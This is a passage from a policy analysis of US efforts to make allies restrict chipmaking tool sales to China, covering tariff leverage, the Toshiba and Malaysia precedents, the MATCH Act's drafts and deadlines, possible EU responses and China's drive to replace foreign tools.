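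| Toolmaker and demand | Chinese sales at stake, per 100 of revenue | US sales, per 100 of revenue | Profit lost by obeying | Break-even tariff if it absorbs all | Break-even tariff if it absorbs half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML 2024, all of China | 36 | 16 | 14.4 | None is enough | None is enough |
| Tokyo Electron, all of China | 42 | 10 | 16.8 | None is enough | None is enough |
| ASML 2026, all of China | 20 | 16 | 8.0 | None is enough | None is enough |
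| ASML 2024, a quarter of China | 9 | 16 | 3.6 | 22.5% | 45% |
| Tokyo Electron, a quarter of China | 10.5 | 10 | 4.2 | None is enough | None is enough |
| ASML 2026, a quarter of China | 5 | 16 | 2.0 | 12.5% | 25% |

The formula slightly overstates the pressure because a price cut also reduces the value subject to the tariff. But it covers only one year, and a company that plans ten years ahead might give in sooner than the table suggests. A toolmaker that left the United States would lose its place in the new fabs that Intel, TSMC, Micron and others are building there, and its Chinese sales may shrink anyway as Chinese toolmakers improve.

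The result depends most on who pays the tariff. An American fab that needs an EUV machine has to buy it from ASML, which therefore has little reason to cut its price, so A is close to zero and the fab pays nearly all of the tariff. If ASML absorbed only a tenth, the tariff in the most favourable row would have to be 125% before ASML gave in. Nikon, the only other source of immersion scanners, is also an allied company.

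Tariffs would be expensive for American fabs. For example, a $20 billion fab that spends $15 billion on tools and buys half of them from allied companies would owe about $1.9 billion, or 9% of the project's cost, if it paid a 25% tariff in full.

Tokyo Electron is easier to pressure with tariffs because Lam and Applied sell similar tools, so it would have to absorb most of the tariff or lose orders. But it sells so much less in North America than in China that losing even a quarter of its Chinese business would hurt it at least as much.

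A secondary tariff falls on all of a country's exports to the United States, so its government has to decide whether protecting one toolmaker is worth the cost. The United States imported about $148 billion of goods from Japan in 2024 and about $34 billion from the Netherlands. If trade did not shrink, an extra ten percentage points of tariff would come to $14.8 billion a year on Japanese goods and $3.4 billion on Dutch goods.

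Tokyo Electron's profit on its Chinese sales, at the same 40%, was about $2.7 billion. Japan would lose more than that even if its exporters absorbed only a fifth of the tariff. Bakolia (2026), in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*, reports that ASML expects sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, which puts its Chinese profit at about €3.6 billion ($4 billion), more than the whole Dutch tariff bill. On these rough numbers, a secondary tariff would be a serious threat to Japan but a weak one to the Netherlands, unless Washington extended it to the entire European Union.

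### The import ban after the Toshiba affair

Congress has previously used access to the American market to punish companies for selling machines to a rival. In 1987 it emerged that Toshiba Machine had sold propeller-milling machines to the Soviet Union, with controllers supplied by Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company. The Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from every company in the Toshiba and Kongsberg groups.

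American companies that depended on Toshiba's components lobbied against the ban, and the law that Congress passed in August 1988 was much narrower. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. The parent companies could still sell to American customers but lost most federal contracts for the same period.

By then Japan had acted. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned in July 1987, prosecutors charged two Toshiba Machine employees, and the government barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. Japan also raised the penalties for breaking its export laws. The threat of losing the American market evidently influenced Japan more than the ban itself did.

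Toshiba's incentive was the opposite of ASML's. The propeller machines brought in roughly $17 million, while Toshiba was selling more than $2 billion of goods a year in the United States. The sale had also broken Japanese law, because Toshiba Machine had lied about the machines to get its export licence. Tokyo could therefore satisfy Washington by enforcing its existing rules, whereas the Netherlands would have to forbid scanner sales that it now licenses.

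### Malaysia's promise

The United States has also offered lower tariffs in return for export controls. The clearest case is its trade agreement with Malaysia, signed on 26 October 2025 and published by Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry as *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*. Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and keep its companies from filling the gaps those controls leave. Malaysia must also cooperate, as far as its own law allows, in restricting its nationals' dealings with organisations on the Entity List. In return, the United States would hold its general tariff on Malaysian goods at 19% and drop it to zero for some products.

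This goes further than anything the Netherlands or Japan has publicly accepted. It covers every unilateral American control rather than an agreed list of tools, and the wording leaves open whether Malaysia would have to copy controls that Washington adds later.

It could matter for parts, because several foreign suppliers manufacture in Malaysia. The Swiss valve maker VAT, for example, has a large factory in Penang. If Malaysia treated a Swiss-owned factory as one of "its companies", VAT might need permission to ship a valve to a listed Chinese toolmaker from Penang but not from Switzerland. Chinese buyers could then order from the Swiss factory, if it had capacity.

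Malaysian critics called the agreement a surrender and objected mainly to Article 5.1, which would require Malaysia to match American import restrictions on third countries. Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, told lawmakers that Malaysia only had to discuss such measures and act if necessary, according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed 'act of surrender' amid sovereignty concerns*. Article 5.1 limits the duty to "shared" security concerns, but it requires that Malaysia "shall adopt" an equivalent measure or agree on a timetable for one.

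The agreement is not in force, so Article 5.2 does not yet oblige Malaysia to control anything. It takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have finished their legal procedures. The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) described it as unratified in June. An economist quoted in VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* gave the same account in late November.

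The Supreme Court's ruling also removed much of what Malaysia was getting. The 19% rate was an IEEPA tariff, so the United States could no longer charge it. In late November Malaysian goods faced only the 10% forced-labour tariff. According to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*, the capacity tariff would go up to 18%, or to 25% if USTR found Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Malaysia's current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, insists that the combined tariffs must not exceed 19%.

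Each side is thus judging the other by an unratified agreement, and USTR could hold Malaysia to its commitments, including its promise on export controls. That promise could also help Malaysia when Section 232 tariffs expand. The two governments said in a joint statement that the United States may consider the agreement's effect on national security when it applies Section 232.

The uncertain reward weakens such deals. Article 7.4 leaves the United States free to impose new tariffs for security and other reasons, and either side can end the agreement with 180 days' notice. A government that built a licensing system for American controls could still lose its tariff relief after the next investigation.

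In a lighter bargain, the European Union accepted a 15% ceiling on most tariffs in August 2025 and agreed to cooperate on export controls, without promising to copy the American ones. On 30 November 2026 its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, noted Washington's assurance that the ceiling would hold and added that controls between allies must be agreed and not imposed, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026). He had told the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, the same thing, so the official who sets tariffs was already hearing complaints about export controls.

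### The argument over using tariffs

Supporters can make a good legal case for tariffs, because every country taxes imports at its own border and a tariff doesn't require the United States to claim authority over a Dutch machine in a Chinese fab. A tariff can also start low and rise in steps, whereas a company that breaks an FDPR may lose American supplies altogether. A government can also present tariff relief to its voters as something it won.

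A secondary tariff would also put pressure on companies outside the chip industry. Tokyo Electron gains from its Chinese sales, but the tariff would hurt Japanese carmakers and machinery companies, giving them a reason to ask their government for stricter controls. Japan is the largest foreign supplier of subsystems, so if the calculation above is roughly right, the tariff threat would be strongest against the country where parts controls most need reinforcing.

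The chip industry objects mainly to the cost. During the Section 232 investigation in 2025, the trade associations SIA and SEMI warned the Commerce Department that tariffs on tools would make American fabs more expensive, undermining the government's aim of making more chips at home. American toolmakers also import many parts. If those were taxed too, Applied and Lam would pay more to build their machines, while Tokyo Electron could build the same kind of machine in Japan without the tax.

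Others think tariffs weaken the cooperation they are supposed to produce. In *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, a CSIS analysis, Gundermann (2026) argues that the proposed tariffs on trading partners will hurt American efforts to deal with excess capacity, which no country can solve alone. Under the November proposals, Malaysian goods could face an 18% tariff and Chinese goods 20%, so countries would get little reward for siding with Washington.

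The European Union could also retaliate. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows countermeasures when a foreign country uses trade restrictions to force a policy change, and a secondary tariff over ASML's sales would closely fit that description. France's trade minister said in November that the EU would "have a response" if American export rules hurt companies such as ASML, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. EU members would have to agree on any countermeasures, and they have been reluctant to use the instrument against Washington.

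### Controls as a bargaining item with China

While Washington has been asking allies for stricter controls, it has been giving up some of its own in deals with Beijing. In 2018, for example, Trump lifted a ban on American supplies to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE during trade talks. Washington made such deals repeatedly in 2025.

In April 2025 China responded to steep new American tariffs by requiring licences to export several rare earths, which are used in magnets for cars, weapons and chipmaking tools. In late May the Commerce Department, citing security, restricted sales of chip-design software to China. The two sides reached an understanding in London in June. China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports, and the department lifted the software restrictions in early July, about six weeks after imposing them.

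The same happened with the affiliates rule that autumn. China responded in October with much broader controls on rare earths, which also applied to foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material. The truce at the end of that month suspended both the rule and China's new controls.

Tariffs have become part of the same exchange. The 0% starting rate on Chinese chips came less than two months after the truce, and EY (2025) linked the two. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports that the capacity tariffs USTR proposed in November 2026 included a 20% ceiling for China, matching the rate in the truce. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments also approved lists of goods for possible tariff cuts, worth $30 billion in each direction. Mondaq's *U.S.-China "30-for-30" Tariff Lists Are Out,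 But Rates And Timing Are Not* (2026) describes the American list as consumer goods such as toys and small appliances, so chipmaking tools were not part of that deal.

Trading chip controls for rare earths works because China can disrupt American factories within weeks by withholding supplies they need, whereas a chip control takes years to have its full effect. An American president under pressure from carmakers has good reason to give up the control. But each such trade teaches Beijing that it can get a new control lifted by threatening to cut off rare earths, and gives both governments a reason to prepare restrictions just to trade them away.

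This may be why the Commerce Department has not followed the AI Action Plan's instruction to restrict subsystems. Beijing would probably see a broad new control on parts as a breach of the truce. But the department had other reasons for delay, and the truce did not stop it from tightening the rules on data centres and chips in November 2026.

The trades make Washington's requests to allies harder to defend. If asked to give up ASML's Chinese sales permanently, a Dutch minister can point out that the United States suspended its own affiliates rule in return for rare earths. American officials can fairly reply that they have kept the main tool controls of 2022 to 2024 in place throughout the truce. USTR opens its hearing on the capacity tariffs on 25 January 2027, about two weeks after the pause on the affiliates rule is due to end.

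## The MATCH Act: a deadline for allies

The AI Action Plan calls for the administration to use the FDPR and tariffs if diplomacy fails, but it sets no date and leaves the choice to the president. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would give allied governments a fixed number of days to restrict chipmaking tools and parts as tightly as the United States does. It would also remove most of the president's discretion, because the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to foreign companies' products if any ally fell short.

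On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Congress still has to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it. An article on a German investor site, *ASML Aktie* (2026), predicted a vote around mid-December. The negotiators had not published their final text when Eastland reported the deal, but her sources described the changes as minimal. Until they do, the House's drafts are the best guide to the details, though the law may differ.

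### How the bill changed after April

Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer introduced the Senate bill in April, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). The first House version was the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), or "April bill". Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, rewrote it for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's session on 22 April as the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (US House of Representatives, 2026), or "committee text". In June he offered the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026), or "June amendment", which would add a lightly revised version to the House defence bill.

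| | April bill | Committee text | June amendment | Senate bill, as Zhang describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for talks | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Longest possible wait | 240 days | 300 days | 300 days | 240 days |
| Immersion DUV scanners | Named | Covered by control-list entry | Covered by control-list entry | Named |
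| Cryogenic etching tools | Named | Not named | Not named | Not reported |
| Servicing at restricted fabs | Licence, always refused | Licence | Licence | Licence, normally refused |

In early December, Hindustan Times reported the allies' deadline as eight months, which matches the House's 240 days. Other reports that week still gave 150 days.

The April bill would have covered four kinds of tool regardless of performance: immersion DUV scanners, cobalt deposition tools, tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory, and cryogenic etchers, which chill the wafer to cut deep, narrow holes in NAND chips. The committee text replaced these names with entries from the US control list as it stood on 1 January 2026. It would still cover immersion scanners, apparently regardless of how accurately they align layers (overlay), because it adopts one entry's description of scanners but omits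 a clause that seems to set the overlay limit. It would no longer cover cryogenic etchers automatically, only those that met the description in a listed entry or that officials added later.

The committee text also removed a broad clause about Chinese companies' partners. Under the April bill, a facility could be off limits, even outside China, because its owner had a joint venture or research agreement with Huawei. Read literally, the clause could have stopped allied companies from supplying a German plant because its owner ran a research project with Huawei.

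By July, lawmakers were trying to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill, a move Beijing denounced as a threat to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 12 November, the chairmen of the House committees on foreign affairs, intelligence and the Chinese Communist Party jointly asked Congress to pass all three bills and a fourth.

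### Which tools and parts

Under the June amendment, officials from the Commerce and State Departments would have 90 days to list "key chokepoint" equipment, including components, and would review the list every year. An item qualifies if no country of concern produces it "in high volume" with capabilities comparable to those of American and allied products. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the secretary of state may add other countries under American arms embargoes.

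Two control-list entries, which cover production and inspection tools and the parts specially designed for them, qualify automatically. For other parts, officials have to apply the test, which depends only on what China can make. A vacuum pump that both Japan and Germany sell could qualify if no Chinese company made a comparable one in volume.

The officials must consider six examples: electrostatic chucks, deep-ultraviolet light sources, certain RF power generators, matching networks, optics and lasers. If they leave one off the list, they must explain why to Congress and certify that the government has no information suggesting it belongs there. Few officials would want to certify that about electrostatic chucks. They could leave out valves, pumps and flow controllers without explanation, because those are not among the examples.

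The committee text compares Chinese products with those of the "global market leader", whereas the June amendment compares them with what the United States and its allies sell. The difference could decide whether RF power supplies count as a chokepoint. Hengyunchang puts its mass-produced models one generation behind the leaders' newest, so they would fail a comparison with the market leader. Under the June wording, an official could argue that Hengyunchang's models match an older German or Japanese one still on sale, and that RF power supplies are therefore no longer a chokepoint.

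The bill would make allies require licences to export listed items to any buyer in China, and normally refuse them. It exempts fabs that a foreign company already owns and runs when the act becomes law, so it would spare the existing Korean and Taiwanese fabs in China but not new foreign-owned ones.

### Which buyers

Some Chinese buyers would lose access to nearly everything, even items that are not on the chokepoint list. The June amendment covers three groups of sites:

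- Fabs in China that make advanced chips, apart from the existing foreign-owned ones.
- Facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that American controls on buyers or end uses restricted on 1 January 2026. The wording leaves unclear whether one restricted fab brings in all of its owner's other fabs.
- Facilities of any toolmaker that has its headquarters, or its parent company's, in China.

The clause on toolmakers would do the most to close the gap in controls on parts. At present a Japanese company can sell NAURA a catalogue-model power supply without a licence. The bill would ask Japan to require a licence for "all applicable items" going to a Chinese toolmaker, and to refuse applications by default. An applicable item is anything that "is or can be made subject to" the EAR, including any foreign product with a chip that American technology presumably helped to make. General-purpose power supplies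 and office printers both contain chips, so they count.

This would go well beyond the Footnote 5 rule, because it would not matter whether the part was specially designed or which fab the finished tool was for.

Chinese parts makers are a possible loophole. The bill's definitions distinguish equipment from "a component therefor", so a company such as Hengyunchang, which makes power supplies but no complete tools, may not count as a toolmaker. It already resells Japanese and German pumps. A Japanese supplier could keep selling it pumps, and the restriction would apply only when Hengyunchang passed them on to NAURA inside China, where American officials can see very little. Officials could close the loophole by putting pumps on the chokepoint list, which applies to every buyer.

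### When would allied controls count as matching?

An ally could copy the American controls or adopt others "having the same practical effect". The bill doesn't define this phrase, and American officials would judge whether an ally had met that standard.

The Dutch government already requires a licence for the immersion scanners that ASML mainly sells, so officials would probably look at how many licences it grants. The Dutch must have approved most of the machines China imported in 2025. The bill lets Washington reimpose its own controls if an ally weakens its rules through "licensing administration policies or practices", which also suggests that a strict list with generous licensing would fail.

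Restricting named buyers would be much harder, because Dutch law has no equivalent of the Entity List. Without new legislation or EU sanctions, the government would have to require licences for a huge range of ordinary exports to the whole world. Meeting the demand for presumed refusal of scanner licences would take only a decision by the minister.

Officials would have to certify that every "allied supplier country" had complied. The term covers any country that makes chokepoint equipment or components and isn't a country of concern, so South Korea, Taiwan and Germany would probably count, and Malaysia might. One government's refusal would prevent certification. Washington could keep the certification confidential, and foreign companies would find it hard to challenge in court, because the bill keeps American export controls exempt from ordinary judicial review.

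### What Commerce would have to do

If officials could not certify that all allies had complied, the Commerce Department "shall" act. It would have to:

- control all chokepoint tools and parts exported to China from the countries that had fallen short;
- prohibit those countries' exports of any applicable item to the restricted fabs and toolmakers;
- require a licence for servicing any applicable item at the restricted sites.

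Commerce could choose to extend the FDPR, end the exemption that covers thirty-three countries, or restrict allied toolmakers' use of American parts, for example by attaching conditions to Cymer's exports of light sources. It could also issue guidance on General Prohibition 10, which covers illegally exported goods. McGuire wanted to use this rule against foreign engineers.

The servicing requirement isn't limited by country, so if Japan complied and the Netherlands did not, Japanese engineers might need American licences too. Commerce could later lift controls on items from a country that had complied, but the bill doesn't clearly extend this power to services.

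The bill would also require Commerce, by day 240, to extend American controls to all American-made chokepoint equipment and impose "comprehensive" restrictions on the listed sites. Under another clause, nothing in the act directs officials to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice. That clause protects American toolmakers from being restricted alone, but it is hard to reconcile with the duty to tighten American controls by a fixed date whether or not the allies have acted.

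The only waiver would extend the talks once. For that, the commerce secretary would have to certify that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls, and that the delay served American security even though China might use the time to stockpile. The president would have no general waiver.

### Servicing and spare parts

The bill defines servicing broadly to include repair, calibration, software updates, training, remote help and sharing good maintenance practice. The April bill would have required licences for such work at restricted sites and directed officials to refuse those licences.

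Late changes softened this. Eastland reported that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not be banned outright from doing so. The House had already made the same change in April. Its committee text requires a licence for servicing but includes no presumption of refusal, so the December concession probably brought the final bill closer to the House's version than to the Senate's.

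Its value is uncertain. Both later House texts require officials to certify each year that they and the allies review servicing applications "under the same standard". The phrase could mean that all governments must use one standard, or that servicing applications must face the same presumption of denial as tool exports.

Spare parts would still face stricter rules than labour. A replacement laser chamber for a scanner at SMIC is an applicable item going to a restricted site, so Commerce would have to prohibit the export even if it licensed an engineer to service the scanner. Without parts, the engineer could recalibrate the scanner, install software and trace faults, but could not keep it running for years. The final text may loosen the rules on spare parts, which would matter more to ASML than the wording on labour.

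The Dutch government rejected the US concession, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, an Italian article based on a Bloomberg report of 4 December. Under it, ASML would still lose most new sales, and US officials would decide whether Dutch engineers could repair Dutch-made machines.

### From enactment to an American licence for a Dutch scanner

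Suppose the president signs the defence bill on 18 December 2026 (a hypothetical date), the bill contains the June amendment's deadlines, and ASML wants to sell a Chinese fab an NXT:1980i immersion scanner.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2026 | The act becomes law and American officials must start talks at once. ASML needs only a Dutch licence. |
| 18 March 2027 | The chokepoint list is due. Immersion scanners are on it automatically. |
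| 17 April 2027 | Officials must tell Congress which allies have not matched the American controls. |
| 15 August 2027 | Officials must certify that all allies have complied or list those that have not. |
| 14 October 2027 | Latest possible date for that decision if the commerce secretary grants the one extension. |
| After the decision | Commerce must apply American controls to the scanner if the Netherlands is on the list. |
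| 18 December 2031 | The act expires. |

The June amendment sets no date for the rule on Dutch machines. If Commerce published the rule on 15 August 2027 and allowed four weeks to comply, as it did in December 2024, ASML would need an American licence as well as its Dutch one from about 12 September. Commerce would probably refuse to grant it. Under the Senate bill's deadline, the decision would come on 17 May 2027, or by 15 August with the full extension.

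The Netherlands could avoid this by refusing scanner licences and finding a way to restrict sales to listed buyers. It has taken three to eleven months to match past American changes, so eight months is a realistic deadline for adding tools to a list. If the Netherlands complied in 2028, Commerce could withdraw the American rule. If a later Dutch government resumed approving sales and American officials found that the control had materially weakened, they would have 60 days to restore the rule.

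China could keep buying in the meantime. If it imported immersion scanners at the 2025 rate of about 90 a year and the Dutch kept approving them, about 59 more would arrive in 240 days and 74 in 300 days. About 37 would arrive before a 150-day deadline. Buyers who expected a ban would probably order faster, although ASML's capacity would limit deliveries.

After the act expired, obligations already incurred under it would continue, and Commerce could probably keep its rules in place under its ordinary powers.

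### Would the deadline work?

The sponsors mainly argue that the allies have had years to close the gap with US controls and have instead let their companies sell more to restricted Chinese buyers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, described its aim as "don't send equipment to make those chips to China". A deadline would also require the allies to act to keep the exemption they received almost without conditions in December 2024.

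South Korea's quick decision on Russia in 2022 supports this argument. But the eight countries that matched the American etching controls on the first day in September 2024 did so through prior agreement and a licence exception. A deadline is most useful with a government that would agree but keeps delaying, and it may do little to move one that objects to being told what to do. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell.

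Some of the objections concern sovereignty more than China. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "a fundamentally wrong principle" for Washington to intervene in foreign companies, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. He also called the bill unnecessary because rules and agreements are already in place. The sponsors can correctly reply that allies could keep their own licensing systems, and that American rules would apply only if those systems produced different results. But this means the Dutch government could avoid the American rules only by adopting a policy with the same results.

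The European Commission disputes that there is a gap. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU and its members had effective controls and that "there is no leakage", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. He may be right if leakage means illegal exports, but the American complaint is mainly about exports that European governments license or don't control. The Commission and Congress agree on the facts about those exports but disagree about whether Chinese fabs should have the machines.

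European politicians also accuse Washington of a double standard, because it lets American companies sell some AI chips to China while trying to stop sales of Dutch machines. The accusation was strong in 2025 and for much of 2026. It would be weaker if Congress passed the whole package. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the bills cleared on 3 December, would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia also says it has stopped selling the H200, the best chip it could license for China, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October.

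Freedom Bunker quotes a different objection from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. The center argues that the bill needs allies that see the same threat, but Europe's main security problem is Russia, and Europeans doubt that Washington still sees Russia as a shared threat. The MATCH Act lists Russia as a country of concern, but that does little to ease the doubt. A government that relies on American protection against Russia may give way on chips, or it may decide to depend less on Washington.

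### What the bill would cost

ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is close to all the revenue it expects from China this year, so it is best read as an upper limit. Sjoerdsma similarly told MPs that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all.

Under the House texts, ASML could still supply existing foreign-owned fabs. It could also sell older, dry DUV scanners to Chinese fabs that make mature chips, unless officials put those scanners on the chokepoint list. They might well do so, because China had no commercially viable DUV scanner of any kind in late 2025. ASML's losses could therefore vary widely, depending in large part on which tools officials list.

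American and Japanese toolmakers would bear some of the cost too. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron get a larger share of their revenue from China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times, and the duty to tighten American controls would also affect Applied. The newspaper reports that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. Without new immersion scanners, China could not expand that production, and the supply of older memory chips would also suffer. Supporters such as McGuire see slower Chinese growth in mature chips as a benefit.

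Opponents also doubt the Act's benefit. Chinese fabs get a yield of only about 40% when they push DUV machines to make advanced chips, compared with the usual 80%, according to industry estimates reported by Hindustan Times. An analyst at Bernstein thinks they cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. These are good reasons to think more scanners won't give China better chips, but China could still use them to make more chips, which is what matters for AI computing power. A fab with a 40% yield can match the output of one with an 80% yield by processing twice as many wafers, which takes more scanners.

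ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up Chinese efforts to build rival machines. Supporters can answer that China began trying to build them long before this bill. How much a ban would speed up those efforts depends on Chinese toolmakers' progress.

### Should the president keep the choice?

Others object that export controls should be left to the executive, because a president may need to delay a control, time it around a summit or trade it for something else. In the example above, the June amendment would make a decision due on 15 August 2027, regardless of trade talks with Beijing or the war in Ukraine. The White House has fought this kind of bill before. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful campaign to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. That act would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

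Limiting that choice is much of the sponsors' purpose. The administration suspended its affiliates rule in exchange for rare earths, and it hasn't issued the subsystem controls that its own plan called for. A law would be harder to trade away, and it would let American negotiators tell an ally asking for more time that they had no power to grant it.

The bill removes less discretion than both sides suggest. Officials would still decide which parts were chokepoints, whether an ally's rules had the same practical effect, and whether to grant licences. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Netherlands could certify a weak Dutch policy in a confidential letter to Congress, which could do little except complain or pass another law. According to Zhang, the Senate bill would leave even more room, because the duty to act would arise only if further delay would materially harm national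 security.

### What the Netherlands and the EU could do

The Dutch government has been trying to stop the bill since spring. Ministers had visited Washington twice by late June, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In early December, parliament and then the cabinet wrote to Congress, and Jetten planned to raise the matter at the G20 summit in Miami. European officials feared they would not reach Congress in time for the final vote, according to UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов раскритиковал MATCH Act США*, which summarised Politico.

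Sjoerdsma wants a joint European response if the bill passes. The Dutch have asked the Commission to quickly examine which instruments could protect European companies, according to *ASML Aktie*. France's trade minister said that all these instruments "remain available" but that Paris would not "react impulsively".

The EU's blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, which are American sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran. It makes foreign judgments based on those laws unenforceable in the EU and lets companies sue for their losses. The Commission could add the MATCH Act to the annex unless the member states or the European Parliament objected within about two months. It updated the annex this way in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran.

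In 2018, European companies such as Total left Iran despite an EU rule against complying with American sanctions, because they feared losing the American market and American banks more than breaking the rule. The same choice would be harder for ASML, which has American customers, thousands of American staff and a light-source factory in California. A ban on complying would hurt ASML and have little effect on Washington. ASML could ask the Commission for permission to comply, which the statute allows when not complying would cause serious damage.

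The statute could also help SMIC. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between Bank Melli Iran and Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary, that a customer can rely on the statute in court. If the evidence suggests that a company ended a contract to comply with an American law listed in the statute's annex, the company has to prove that it had another reason. If the MATCH Act were added to the annex, a Chinese fab with a valid Dutch export licence could sue ASML for failing to deliver.

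The Anti-Coercion Instrument targets the foreign government instead of the European company. The MATCH Act fits the instrument's definition of coercion unusually well, because it states the policy that allies must adopt and the consequences if they don't. The Commission would normally have four months to examine the case, and the member states would then have eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion had occurred. After trying talks, the EU could raise tariffs, restrict American services or investment, or shut American companies out of public contracts. An investigation opened in January 2027 could reach the vote before the August deadline.

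The Netherlands' strongest leverage is ASML, because American fabs cannot make advanced chips without its machines. Jetten would not say whether he would use that leverage, only that "we must be prepared for everything". His government requires licences for exports outside the EU, although a general EU authorisation covers most dual-use goods going to the United States. Restricting ASML's exports would hurt its best customers, and Washington could respond by holding up Cymer's light sources, which would stop ASML's production too. Neither threat is very credible, because each side could do the other so much damage.

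The Netherlands might also let the deadline pass. ASML would lose roughly the same sales whether The Hague or Washington refused the licences, but if the Dutch refused them, Beijing could retaliate against the Netherlands. Sjoerdsma has said he sees no sign of Chinese retaliation, because Beijing regards the bill as an American matter. That may hold only as long as the restriction stays American. A Dutch government could reasonably prefer to protest loudly and let Washington take the blame, although it would then lose control over licences for its most important company.

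### Japan's position

Japan appears to have said very little in public about the bill. Its government may prefer to negotiate in private, as it did over the unpublished agreement of January 2023.

For parts, Japan's response would matter more than the Netherlands'. Under existing law, Japan could add electrostatic chucks, flow controllers and RF generators to its control list and presume denial of licenses to export them to China. Stopping all sales to SMIC or NAURA would be harder under that law, which also doesn't cover Japanese companies' factories abroad. The bill would leave regulation of those factories to the host country or the US Commerce Department.

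If Japan added those parts and the Netherlands refused to tighten its controls further, the bill could still achieve much of its aim for Chinese-built etchers, since Japanese companies are the main foreign source of some parts those tools need. Any further limits on ASML's scanners would then have to come from American rules. If the Netherlands agreed and Japan refused, Chinese fabs would struggle to get scanners, but Chinese toolmakers could keep buying Japanese chucks and power supplies until Commerce restricted those parts itself.

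## China's replacement of foreign tools and its countermeasures

How much the MATCH Act could achieve depends on how long Chinese fabs will need foreign tools and parts. Beijing has wanted to end that dependence for at least twenty years. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, written by Gregory Allen in late 2024, describes a 2006 science plan that called for self-sufficiency in chip technology and a 2015 roadmap that added deadlines. Chinese companies were to supply 30% of the process tools for 20 to 14 nanometre chips and build immersion DUV machines by 2025, and to build EUV machines by 2030.

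### How Chinese companies replace foreign tools

The state's main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47 billion) in 2024. Most of its money for toolmakers came from the 2019 round, according to CSET, and Chinese analysts expect the 2024 round to favour tools again, especially lithography. Toolmakers also get other state support, such as the $1.3 billion NAURA received in 2021, before the main American tool controls.

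For years this money did little to win customers. Fabs kept choosing foreign machines because a bad tool can ruin wafers worth far more than the fab saves by buying it. Under an unofficial rule, Beijing now reportedly approves a fab's expansion only if at least half of the new equipment is Chinese (van Gerven, 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). The memory maker YMTC has already passed that mark at its third fab in Wuhan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*.

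A new Chinese tool must go through trials before a fab will rely on it. Typically the fab runs the same kind of wafer through the Chinese machine and a foreign one, measures the differences and sends the results to the toolmaker, whose engineers adjust the machine and try again. Toolmakers need this feedback as much as they need money, because they can't find most faults in their own workshops. Hwatsing, which makes polishing tools that flatten the wafer between steps, says that SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT use its machines. China's share of the world market for polishing tools rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, almost entirely because of Hwatsing.

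Chinese companies also learn from the foreign machines they already own and from people who worked on them. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a team of about 100 recent graduates who take apart and reassemble components from DUV and EUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who succeeds gets a bonus. Since 2019 the government has offered chip specialists working abroad signing bonuses that start at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The recruits include Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology.

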